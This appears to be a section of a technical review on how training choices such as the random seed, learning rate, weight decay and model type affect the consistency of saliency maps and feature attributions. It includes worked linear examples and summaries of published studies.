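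On digits, combining the predictions of ten ResNets in an ensemble gave explanations that were more consistent across training runs than those of a single ResNet18, but still far less consistent than those of the support vector machine. On X-rays, the ensemble was more accurate than a single DenseNet (81% against 76%), but its explanations were hardly more consistent. Integrated Gradients gave lower consistency values than SHAP where both were available (0.17 against 0.33 for the DenseNet, and 0 against 0.07 for the two-layer network).

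### What the consistency score measures

A consistency of 5% means only that a classifier can usually tell which model a map came from. The maps may still be nearly identical, because a tiny difference is enough if it is always there. Suppose model b's maps are copies of model a's, except that one corner pixel, which is always 0 in a's maps, is always 0.001 in b's. No user would notice the difference, but a classifier could in principle use that pixel to identify the model every time, which would make M equal to 1 and C equal to 0.

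The score can also miss large differences. Suppose model a highlights the ears in half of the cat pictures and the tail in the other half, and model b does the reverse. Every map differs between the two models, but both produce the same mixture of ear maps and tail maps, and the classifier receives the maps without the pictures they explain. It therefore does no better than chance, so C is 1.

How M was scored matters too. Watson and colleagues describe it as the average training accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation, which is ambiguous because cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data and scores on the remaining tenth. If they scored the classifier on its own training maps, it could have memorized them. A logistic regression with 784 inputs, one per pixel of a digit image, can generally separate up to 785 maps perfectly, whichever model each came from. With 300 maps from each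 of two models, M could reach 1 even if the maps differed only by random noise.

Memorization probably isn't the main explanation for the low scores. X-ray maps have many more pixels than digit maps, which makes memorizing easier, yet the X-ray networks scored as more consistent. The support vector machines also scored 0.94 under the same procedure. The finding that retrained networks produce distinguishable maps is therefore fairly safe, but C can't measure how far apart those maps are.

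Watson and colleagues show the differences for three X-rays. Some of these differences lie over the lungs and heart, and others in the background, where no sign of disease should be. They attribute the differences to the models rather than the explanation methods, partly because two standard scores for the quality of an explanation were only weakly correlated with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). They also compared the layers of networks trained from different seeds and found the final layers similar and the convolutional layers very different. The layer comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks with different internal layers can still compute the same function, in which case Integrated Gradients would give the same maps.

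The study did not vary the learning rate. It changed the seed, the data order and the dropout rate, and found similar consistency for all three, from which Watson and colleagues infer that deep networks are sensitive to all training hyperparameters. Of the three, only the dropout rate is a setting that people tune. For the two-layer convolutional network, consistency was 0.09 when the dropout rate changed and 0.06 when only the seed changed. If the dropout rate had an effect beyond the variation that any retraining brings, its figure should be lower than the seed's, but scores this close to zero could hardly fall further. So the study can't separate a hyperparameter's effect from seed noise.

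### How large is seed noise?

In a hyperparameter study, seed noise adds to every difference between models. Treat each map as the average map for its setting, μ, plus a random deviation with variance σ² that depends on the seed. If the seeds are independent, the expected squared distance between a map from setting a and a map from setting b is

‖μₐ − μᵦ‖² + σₐ² + σᵦ²

while two maps from setting a differ by 2σₐ² on average. Suppose networks trained at the same learning rate differ by 0.30, and networks trained at two different rates differ by 0.36. Then the learning rate accounts for only 0.06 of the difference.

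Estimates of seed noise vary widely. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports that, in text classifiers, on average 40 to 60% of the most important input units differ from seed to seed. In one example, two sentiment classifiers with the same settings had their highest attention weights on completely different words. Some networks use attention weights to combine information from different words. These weights are part of the network, not the output of a saliency method, so the percentage may not carry over to saliency maps.

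How much the explanations differ also depends on the dataset. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) compares attention in eight models that differ only in their starting weights. Attention stayed surprisingly similar across the models on a set of film reviews, but on a medical dataset it varied widely for one of the two classes. The eight models served as a baseline for an earlier experiment by Jain and Wallace, who had deliberately constructed attention weights very different from the trained ones. Their result looked less impressive for the class where changing the starting weights alone caused large differences.

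Stability also depends on what a study computes from the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each image into regions, scores each region's contribution and correlates the scores between models. The paper acknowledges that individual maps vary with the seed, but most of the correlations stayed stable when the networks were retrained from other seeds. A summary over many images can therefore be stable even when the map for any one image isn't. Such a summary helps someone studying a model's general behaviour, but not a doctor who wants to know why the network flagged a particular X-ray.

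### Gene panels and the choice of grid

Some models have no seed noise, so researchers can see a hyperparameter's effect on its own. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses such models to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The explanation is a list of the 50 most important genes, which researchers might then study in the laboratory.

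The models are logistic regressions with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which works much like weight decay. For a given dataset and penalty strength, this training problem has exactly one best solution, whatever the seed. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and trained a model at each of 100 penalty strengths on every split, for 10,000 models in all. Models from the same split differ only because of their penalty strengths.

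A penalty on squared weights can change the ranking of features even without any randomness. Suppose genes A and B always have the same activity, gene G varies independently, and the correct output is the activity of A (or B) plus 0.7 times that of G. All three have the same variance. With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, the best weights are 1/(2 + λ) for A and for B, and 0.7/(1 + λ) for G. With almost no penalty, A and B get about 0.5 each and G gets about 0.7, so G ranks first. At λ = 4, A and B get about 0.17 each and G gets 0.14, so G ranks last. The penalty shrinks the weights of A and B proportionally less because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1.

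Something like this may have happened in the real data, although Bensmail doesn't claim to have established the cause. The strongly and weakly penalized models both had a mean accuracy of around 98%, differing by only 0.21 percentage points, but their top-50 lists shared only about 34 genes. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 divisions and for weakly penalized models in none. CCK was in the top 50 for strongly penalized models in 2 divisions and for weakly penalized models in 87.

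Researchers often train models over a grid of settings and average the explanations, hoping for a more reliable result. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers doing this, each averaging the explanations from ten penalty strengths on each of ten divisions of the patients. Moving the centre of the grid from strong to weak penalties changed the mean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, but it also changed the reported genes. Twelve genes typical of weakly penalized models appeared in no report from the strong-penalty grid, and seven of the twelve typical of strongly penalized models, including HMGCS2, appeared in no report from the weak-penalty grid. Excluding 25 genes that models at both ends of the range share, the two grids' top-ten lists had only 2.4 genes in common on average.

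The average usually matched one of the trained models fairly well, with about 41 of its 50 genes in that model's own top 50. But the position of the grid largely determined which model it matched (rank correlation 0.92 across 350 simulated researchers). For 43 of the first 50 researchers, the averaged list combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any model they had trained, so it was not the explanation of any model whose accuracy they had checked.

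This is the clearest evidence that a hyperparameter can change an explanation while accuracy stays almost the same, and seed noise can't be the reason here. The training problem for support vector machines also has essentially one solution, so their 94% consistency across seeds is expected. It doesn't show that their explanations would stay the same if their own penalty changed, since Watson and colleagues didn't vary it.

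However, the study is about linear models and gene lists, so it provides little evidence about how the effect of a setting would compare with that of the seed in a neural network. Bensmail trained neural networks on the same data but varied only the seed. Two networks' SHAP explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For the logistic regressions, the average works out to about 0.94 over the whole range of penalties, a millionfold change in strength. So the networks' explanations varied more with the seed alone than the linear models' explanations did with the penalty.

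Part of that spread came from the about 3% of networks whose explanations pointed in nearly the opposite direction. Without them, the average rises to about 0.93. These reversals may not reflect a difference in behavior, because SHAP explained the network's raw score for one class, before its conversion to a probability. Adding the same quantity to both classes' raw scores changes that explanation but not the probabilities.

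Changing the training data can matter more than either. Bensmail also reconstructed a published procedure for finding genes linked to radiation resistance and used it to train models on 20 different samples of the patients. Two of these models shared about nine of their top 50 genes. The choice of patients to explain did not cause this disagreement, because two models explained on the same 40 patients disagreed just as much, while one model explained on two separate groups of patients gave nearly the same list. The models differed in accuracy, so this is a weaker example of underspecification than the penalty study.

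### Trees, linear models and neural networks

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) compares different kinds of model instead of different settings. It uses 24 tabular datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. On each dataset, it trains four tree-based models and one logistic regression, all with default hyperparameters and three seeds. It then compares the models' SHAP feature rankings on the test cases where all five predict the same label, which are about 68% of the total.

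The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear model. More than three quarters of all pairs differed in at least one of the top three features. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the main reason for a high-risk prediction was typically prior convictions in one tree model and age in the linear model.

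Some of this disagreement is expected. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features. A tree can learn that work experience matters more for people with a degree, and its SHAP value for experience then depends on education. The models are different functions, even when they agree on a label. The trees were also slightly more accurate, at 82 to 83% on average, compared with 79% for the linear model.

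The size of the gap may also depend on the explanation software. SHAP values were exact for the tree models but approximated from 1,000 samples for the linear model. LIME works the same way for every kind of model, by fitting a simple linear model around each case. With LIME, the gap was 0.078 on five of the datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear models, which could make different models look alike. That may be right, but the gap on those five datasets could also be smaller with either method.

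To rule out seed noise, the study trained XGBoost, one of the tree programs, on the same data with different seeds. The explanations had a correlation of exactly 1.000, and Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains nothing. But as Bensmail points out, boosted trees like these are deterministic unless each tree is trained on a random part of the data or features. XGBoost doesn't do this by default, so the control probably compared each model with an exact copy of itself. When Bensmail turned on random sampling, the average cosine similarity between seeds was still 0.98 for SHAP. Seed noise in boosted trees therefore seems to be small, but the control couldn't show this.

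The study doesn't isolate hyperparameter effects either, because it leaves the main models' settings at their defaults. In a further comparison that adds neural networks, the type of model makes much less difference. The explanations from two neural networks had a mean correlation of 0.552, compared with 0.509 for a neural network and either a tree or a linear model. Thackshanaramana attributes the low agreement between neural networks to their sensitivity to starting weights and data order. If so, retraining a neural network changed its explanations almost as much as replacing it with a different kind of model.

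## How does the learning rate change a saliency map?

Two networks trained at different learning rates will usually have different saliency maps, if only because retraining alone changes the maps. The learning rate itself can change a map in two ways, by changing what the network learns and by changing some part of the map that has little to do with the predictions. The simplest case involves only two features and a training run that stops early.

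### A model with two correlated features

The following linear model is an illustration and is not meant to describe deep networks. A core feature x₁ and a bias feature x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ measures the strength of the bias. The label is x₁, so the best model ignores x₂. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the loss is half the mean squared error, and gradient descent starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0.

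The gradient of the loss is (w₁ − 1) + ρw₂ for the first weight and ρ(w₁ − 1) + w₂ for the second. The sum and the difference of the weights are easier to follow than the weights themselves. Both should end at 1. Adding the two gradients shows that each step multiplies the remaining gap in the sum by 1 − η(1 + ρ). Subtracting them shows that each step multiplies the gap in the difference by 1 − η(1 − ρ). After t steps, therefore:

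w₁ + w₂ = 1 − (1 − η(1 + ρ))ᵗ

w₁ − w₂ = 1 − (1 − η(1 − ρ))ᵗ

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving gives the weight on the bias feature:

w₂ = ½[(1 − η(1 − ρ))ᵗ − (1 − η(1 + ρ))ᵗ]

With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the gap in the sum shrinks by 19% per step and the gap in the difference by only 1%. Because the two features nearly always rise and fall together, the errors depend mostly on the total weight and only slightly on how the model divides it. Early in training, the model splits the weight almost equally, and it needs many more steps to move the weight off the bias feature.

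The gradient map is again (w₁, w₂), so the bias feature's share of it is w₂/(w₁ + w₂). For ρ = 0.9:

| Learning rate | Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Bias feature's share of the map | Squared error (share of label variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.03% |

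After 50 steps, the bias feature gets about 30% of the map at the lower learning rate and about 4% at the higher one. The error is below 2% of the label variance in both cases, so someone who looked only at the error might accept either model, even though the one trained at the lower rate relies much more on the bias feature.

The last two rows show that the learning rate matters here only because it determines how far training has progressed. Ten steps at 0.5 get as far as fifty at 0.1. With enough steps, both runs reach (1, 0). They also match if both stop at the same error, since by then both the error and w₂ depend almost entirely on the gap in the difference. A researcher can therefore test for this cause by giving the slower run more time, or by stopping every run at the same training loss. Comparing networks after a fixed number of epochs, as in the collection that Karimi and colleagues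 used, doesn't rule it out.

### Why deep networks can keep the difference

The loss in this example has a single minimum, so every run that converges ends there. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the learning rate can affect which one training reaches.

Having many minima isn't enough, though. If ρ is exactly 1, all weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Yet gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5) at every learning rate for which it converges, because both weights get the same update at every step. The minima also have to differ in sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction. If the curvature in some direction is s, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηs. When s exceeds 2/η, the distance grows, and training can't settle there. (This is why the first worked example broke down above η = 0.4. The sharpness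 there is 1² + 2² = 5, and 2/5 = 0.4.)

Sharpness varies across a neural network's loss surface, so a high learning rate rules out the sharper minima and leaves the flatter ones. It can't select among minima this way in a linear model with squared error, because the sharpness is the same everywhere and a high rate therefore rules out either every minimum or none.

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-input network, f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, which is small enough to show how this works. The paper measures no saliency maps, but the network's gradient map is (w₁², w₂²), which we write as (m₁, m₂). The network fits the training example x = (1, 2) with output 1 whenever m₁ + 2m₂ = 1, and the sharpness at those solutions is 4m₁ + 16m₂. The sharpness is therefore 8 for the solution with map (0, ½) and 4 for the one with map (1, 0).

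Suppose both weights start at 0.1. At η = 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20, which rules out no maps. The weight on x₂ grows faster because x₂ is the larger input, and training ends with a map of about (0.08, 0.46). At η = 0.3, the limit is 6.67, and only maps with m₁ of at least ⅓ satisfy it. Training first heads for the same region, then jumps back and forth across the minimum while m₁ slowly grows. The map settles at roughly a third on each feature. Both networks fit the training example exactly, and further training would change neither map.

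The learning rate can change the saliency map only up to a limit. Matveev and colleagues point out that gradient descent diverges at many learning rates for which sufficiently flat solutions exist, so training may never reach the flattest one.

They also looked for the same selection in larger networks, using a basic setup of two hidden layers of 200 units trained on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR10. Every run started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss, so unfinished training doesn't explain the differences between runs. Each step used all the training images, which removed the noise of small batches. Up to a critical learning rate, the trained networks hardly differed in sharpness or in the overall size of their weights. Above it, higher learning rates gave lower sharpness, roughly 2/η, and generally larger weights. The pattern recurred in convolutional networks,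 a ResNet and a vision transformer, and with different activation functions and loss thresholds.

If saliency maps followed the same pattern, switching between two low learning rates would change them little, and switching between two high ones might change them a lot. This is an inference, and it could be wrong because two networks can have equal sharpness and equally large weights and still rely on different features. Matveev and colleagues also found that, even below the critical rate, training did not always stay close to the path it would take at a vanishingly small rate.

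In some of their settings, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate. Some pairs of rates, one below the optimum and one above it, must therefore have about the same test error but different sharpness.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* provides the closest measurement on actual maps. It found that attributions are less sensitive at high learning rates. This fits the idea that high rates select different solutions, but it doesn't show which features the maps highlight.

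### Smaller input gradients

Flat minima are a property of the weights, while a gradient map depends on the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, connect the two through the first layer, where the network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to the result of that multiplication. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is δxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀδ. Both contain δ, so if one is small, the other tends to be small too:

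‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f with respect to W₁‖

At a minimum where the network fits every training example, the curvatures in all directions add up to the average squared gradient of f with respect to the weights. A flat minimum therefore limits the input gradients if the first-layer weights stay moderate. Ma and Ying also require that training with small batches be stable at the minimum, and they derive an upper bound on the input gradients. If the first-layer weights stay the same size, this bound is proportional to 1/√η, so quadrupling the learning rate η halves it.

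The gradients themselves don't necessarily halve, because the bound is too loose to predict their size. In its simplest form, the bound contains the factor √(2N/η), where N is the number of weights. For a million weights and η = 0.1, that factor is about 4,500.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion MNIST and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR10, and measured the average size of the input gradients at the solutions. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both tended to give smaller gradients. Ma and Ying also checked the assumption about the first layer in the Fashion MNIST network. The size of W₁ rose from about 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps, with almost all of the growth in the first 20,000.

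Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Gradient descent with steps of finite size doesn't follow the slope of the loss L exactly. To a good approximation, it follows the slope of a modified loss:

L + (η/4) · ‖gradient of L with respect to the weights‖²

The extra term works like a penalty on steep regions that grows with the learning rate. Under certain conditions, the pressure towards small weight gradients also makes the input gradients smaller. Dherin and colleagues measure the input gradients using geometric complexity, which is the squared size of the network's gradient maps for all classes, not just the predicted one, averaged over the training data.

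They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 at several learning rates. All the networks reached zero training loss, but those trained at higher rates had lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Smaller batches had the same effect. The main experiments used plain gradient descent on small batches, but most were repeated with momentum (which carries part of each step over to the next) and with Adam, and the conclusions were very similar.

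There is direct evidence that the learning rate changes the magnitude of gradient maps in image networks, but magnitude doesn't determine which pixels a map highlights. For example, the maps (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) produce the same heatmap once the software scales each to its own maximum, as it usually does, even though the distance between the raw maps is positive. A study that compares raw gradients across learning rates could therefore report a large change in the explanations when the networks highlight the same pixels.

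Flatter solutions don't always have smaller gradient maps either. In the small network with f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, the map is (1, 0) at the flattest solution and (0, ½), half as long, at the sharpest. This doesn't contradict Ma and Ying's inequality, because the weights are larger at the flatter solution. Matveev and colleagues found that high learning rates lead to larger weights in ordinary networks too, so the trend towards smaller gradients has to be checked in each case.

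### Explanations that are harder to reproduce

The learning rate may also affect how much the maps vary from one training run to the next. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley et al., 2023) studies how explanations change when a developer retrains a model on slightly different data. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and gives low income as the main reason. If the applicant then earns more but the retrained model relies mainly on the credit score, the explanation was of little use.

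Their theory has two steps. With θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights before and after retraining, the first step limits how far the weights move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C

Here d is the distance between the two datasets, L measures how strongly the first model reacts to small changes in its input, γ is the strength of weight decay, and C is a small constant. In the second step, the average change in the gradient map is at most ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ times a constant measuring how sensitive the gradients are to the weights. Stronger weight decay should therefore keep the explanations closer together.

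The learning rate appears in neither step. The theory assumes that training finds a unique minimum for each dataset, which removes any lasting effect of the learning rate, just as in the model with two correlated features. The only evidence about the learning rate comes from an experiment.

For this experiment, Meyer and colleagues used HELOC, a table of 9,871 loan applicants with 23 features, and networks with five layers of 50 units. They trained a base model, then retrained it ten times from the same starting weights on copies of the data with a little random noise added. The default learning rate was 0.2, and the base model trained for 30 epochs. After each epoch of retraining, they measured how far the new gradients were from those of the base model. They also counted how many features appeared in both models' top five with the same sign.

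When all the models trained with a higher learning rate, their gradients agreed less, and agreement peaked earlier in retraining. The gradients agreed more when the rate started lower or decayed during training. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a higher rate moves the base model further from its starting weights. The retrained models' weights move in slightly different directions because their data differ, so the further they move, the further apart they end up. This hypothesis is plausible and fits their finding that agreement also fell when the base model trained for more epochs.

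For the same reason, agreement between maps isn't always a good sign. At a learning rate of zero, every model would keep the same starting weights, so the maps would agree perfectly. A low rate could produce agreement partly because the networks have learned less. Decay can have this effect too. With a decay value of 0.9, training stopped after around 20 epochs. Comparing models at equal training loss would distinguish stable explanations from agreement caused by incomplete training.

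The size of the gradients also complicates the results. In a separate experiment on life-expectancy data, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 roughly halved the distance between the weights of the base and retrained models, from 3.50 to 1.79. The distance between their gradients fell by a factor of 50, from 0.150 to 0.003. Such a large drop suggests that the gradients had become very small, in which case they would be close together even if they highlighted different features.

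Unlike the work on flat minima, this experiment measured explanations directly, but it used tabular data and only compared models trained at the same learning rate. It therefore shows how reproducible a map is at each rate, but not how far the average map at a low rate is from the average map at a high one. In the formula for the expected squared distance between two maps, ‖μₐ − μᵦ‖² + σₐ² + σᵦ², the experiment concerns the σ terms, with the variation coming from noise in the data instead of the seed.

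When comparing learning rates, a difference in how much the maps vary can be mistaken for a shift in the average map. Suppose the variance of the maps is 0.10 at the low rate and 0.20 at the high rate, and the average maps are identical. Two low-rate maps then differ by 0.20 on average, while a low-rate and a high-rate map differ by 0.30. Someone who estimated the noise only at the low rate would wrongly attribute the extra 0.10 to a shift in the average map.

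### Inputs that the training data leave open

A saliency map also depends on how a network behaves for inputs that never occur in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study this with functions of variables that are always 1 or −1. In one of their examples, a network has to learn the majority vote of three people, but the training data contain no case in which the first two both vote −1. The majority can be written as

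½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

On every vote in the training data, another function gives the same result:

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

The second function multiplies at most two variables together, so its degree is 2 instead of 3. Abbe and colleagues prove that several simple kinds of network, trained from small starting weights or in similar idealized conditions, learn the function with the least weight on high-degree terms. They find the same tendency in experiments with transformers.

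The two functions have different gradient maps even for some votes that occur in training. For (1, −1, 1), both output 1. The majority function's gradient map is (1, 0, 1), because changing either the first or the third vote would change the result. The second function's gradient map is (0, 0, 1). In the training data, whenever the second person votes −1, the first votes 1, so a network can fit those cases without using the first vote.

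Abbe and colleagues note that very large learning rates can weaken the preference for low-degree functions, putting more weight on the high-degree terms. If so, raising the rate could move the map for (1, −1, 1) from (0, 0, 1) towards (1, 0, 1), but they did not measure saliency maps. Their observation also concerns unusually high rates, so it offers little guidance on the rates developers normally try. For bias features in photographs, developers would need to test separately what a network does when the animal and the watermark indicate different classes.

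### A part of the map that doesn't affect the predictions

So far, a different map has meant a different function. A classifier's map can also change while all its predicted probabilities stay the same. Most classifiers compute a raw score fᵢ for each class, known as a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

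For example, if a network's cat logit is x₁ and its dog logit is −x₁, the gradient map for "cat" is (1, 0). Adding 3x₂ to both logits changes the map to (1, 3), so x₂ has a higher saliency than x₁ even though it doesn't affect any probability. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have the same problem when applied to a logit, because the added term changes the logit.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a deliberately altered version of VGG19, an image network. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits repeatedly highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises the possibility that two ordinary training runs could produce networks that differ in this way.

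A short calculation shows how the learning rate might contribute. For one training example, the derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to logit j is pⱼ − yⱼ, where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the pⱼ and the yⱼ sum to 1 over the classes, so the derivatives sum to zero. In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of features computed by the layers below. Plain gradient descent without weight decay therefore leaves the sum of the classes' weight vectors in that layer at its random initial value.

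The average logit is thus an essentially random mixture of the network's features, which change during training. A different learning rate can lead to different features, and so to a different average logit, whose gradient is part of every class's map. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and experiments would have to measure how large that part is in practice and how much it varies with the learning rate. Adam gives each weight its own step size and so doesn't preserve the sum, but the loss still doesn't directly constrain which function the logits share.

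Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look so orderly when they could be almost anything. They hypothesize that the logits capture, as a by-product, what typical images of each class look like. When they trained networks to capture this better, the gradient maps became more structured and, by their measures, more informative. A ResNet18 trained this way was less accurate, at 72.20% on CIFAR100 compared with 78.01%. They did not vary the learning rate, but their result suggests that training can change the quality of a map through something other than the features that separate the classes.

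Dherin and colleagues compute geometric complexity from logits, so the shared part affects it too. Part of the drop in geometric complexity at a higher learning rate could in principle come from a smaller shared part, which would not change how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

Explaining the probability instead of the logit removes the effect of any function added to every logit, but it makes the map depend on the network's confidence. With two classes, the gradient of p₁ is p₁(1 − p₁) times the difference between the two logit gradients. This factor is 0.09 when p₁ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p₁ is 0.99, so a network that becomes more confident at another learning rate will have a much fainter map even if it uses the same features. Subtracting the average logit from the logit of interest before computing the map avoids both problems, since the shared function cancels and the map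 doesn't fade merely because the probability approaches 1.

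## Does the best learning rate depend on the strength of the dataset bias?

In theory it does, but a stronger bias can raise or lower the best rate, depending on what "best" means. Some developers want the rate that gives the lowest loss on new data from the same source as the training set, with the same bias. Others want the rate that gives the highest accuracy on data where the bias feature is no longer correlated with the label. Still others use the highest rate at which training stays stable, because it saves time.

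### Best on which data?

Suppose a watermark agrees with the label in 95% of the training images for a cat-and-dog classifier. Trained at a low learning rate, the network correctly classifies 99% of the images that follow this pattern but only 40% of those that break it. At a high learning rate, those figures are 96% and 80%. The low rate is therefore slightly more accurate on new images from the same source (96% versus 95%), but the high rate is more accurate if both groups count equally (88% versus 70%).

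Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, put this choice into a formula. If group k makes up a share pₖ of the training data and the network's accuracy on it is Aₖ, the network's score is

A(q) = Σₖ pₖ^q Aₖ / Σₖ pₖ^q

When q = 1, the groups count in proportion to their share of the training data, and when q = 0 they count equally. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour (the label) correlates with gender. For each training method, they trained nine networks, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, and picked the best one for each value of q they tried, from −1 to 2. For three of the methods designed to counteract bias, accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, depended heavily on q.

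### Best rates in the two-feature model

The linear model with a core feature x₁ and a bias feature x₂ allows an exact comparison. It predicts a number, so squared error on data where the two features are uncorrelated replaces accuracy on data without the bias.

One step from zero gives the weights (η, ρη). On data like the training set, the squared error is then

1 − 2η(1 + ρ²) + η²(1 + 3ρ²)

which is lowest at η = (1 + ρ²)/(1 + 3ρ²). On data with uncorrelated features, the error is 1 − 2η + η²(1 + ρ²), which is lowest at η = 1/(1 + ρ²). The table compares these rates with those for other goals:

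| Goal | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable training: upper limit, 2/(1 + ρ) | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Lowest error after one step, data like the training set | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Lowest error after one step, uncorrelated features | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Lowest error after many steps, either kind of data | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Lowest rate that brings the bias feature's share of the map down to about 4% in 50 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |

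A stronger bias lowers the largest stable learning rate but raises the rate needed to move weight off the bias feature in the same time. Stability depends on the curvature along the sum of the weights, 1 + ρ, which increases with the bias. Training moves weight off the bias feature along the difference of the weights, where the curvature is 1 − ρ, so a stronger bias slows this process at a given learning rate.

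As the number of steps grows, the best rate approaches 1 for any ρ between 0 and 1. At η = 1, each step multiplies the gap in the sum by −ρ and the gap in the difference by ρ. Any other rate makes one of the gaps shrink more slowly, and that gap eventually accounts for nearly all the error.

The last row of the table gives a minimum learning rate, not an optimal one. At ρ = 0.5, every rate from about 0.1 to 1.3 keeps the bias feature's share within 4% after 50 steps. At ρ = 0.9, only rates from about 0.5 to 1.0 do. So a default rate of 0.1 is good enough for the weaker bias but not for the stronger one.

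As before, a model can have a low error on biased data but a much higher error when the features are uncorrelated. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 1.8% of the label variance on biased data and 18% on uncorrelated data. At ρ = 0.5, the same learning rate gives 0.15% and 0.3%.

At ρ = 0.99, the developer would need a learning rate of 5 to close the gap in the difference as quickly. Training diverges above about 1, so the developer would have to train for longer instead.

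### How bias strength changes the speed of learning

Neural networks also learn core features more slowly when the bias is strong. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured this in *Complexity Matters* using inputs of 1 and −1. In one task, the label is the core feature, a product of ten inputs, and the bias feature is a product of four others. Products of more inputs are harder to learn, so the researchers could control the difficulty of each feature. Bias strength, λ, is the share of training examples in which the two features agree, and their correlation is ρ = 2λ − 1.

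They trained two-layer networks of 100 units on a constant supply of new examples and counted the epochs until the predictions closely followed the core feature. Bias strength made little difference up to about λ = 0.8 (a correlation of 0.6), but training took much longer beyond that. With new examples always available, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99, but when the training set was fixed, a strong bias left them significantly worse at the end of training.

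Part of the slowdown follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network has learned the bias feature and nothing else. Its best strategy is to predict the label that the bias feature indicates with probability λ. On the share λ of examples where the features agree, it is then off by 1 − λ, and on the remaining share 1 − λ it is off by λ. Each group contributes λ(1 − λ) to the gradient for the core feature, for a total of 2λ(1 − λ). Without any bias the total is ½, so the bias shrinks the gradient by a factor of

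4λ(1 − λ)

The factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. It equals 1 − ρ², the share of the label's variance that the bias feature doesn't explain. The core feature gets a weak signal because the bias feature already explains most of the label.

This factor falls smoothly, so it doesn't explain why the slowdown starts suddenly near 0.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes. The bias feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain bias strength, and units that have learned a strong bias are hard to retrain.

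Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when the bias feature gets ahead. If βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the bias and core features, and α is the share of training examples that follow the bias, the network learns the bias feature faster at the start if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

If the bias feature is twice as strong as the core feature, this happens once α exceeds 0.75. If it is four times as strong, the threshold is 0.625, and if the two are equally strong, this never happens. The gradients that Qiu and colleagues calculate for the start of training have the same form. The threshold should therefore depend on how easy the bias feature is to learn, so a value near 0.8 is unlikely to hold for every dataset.

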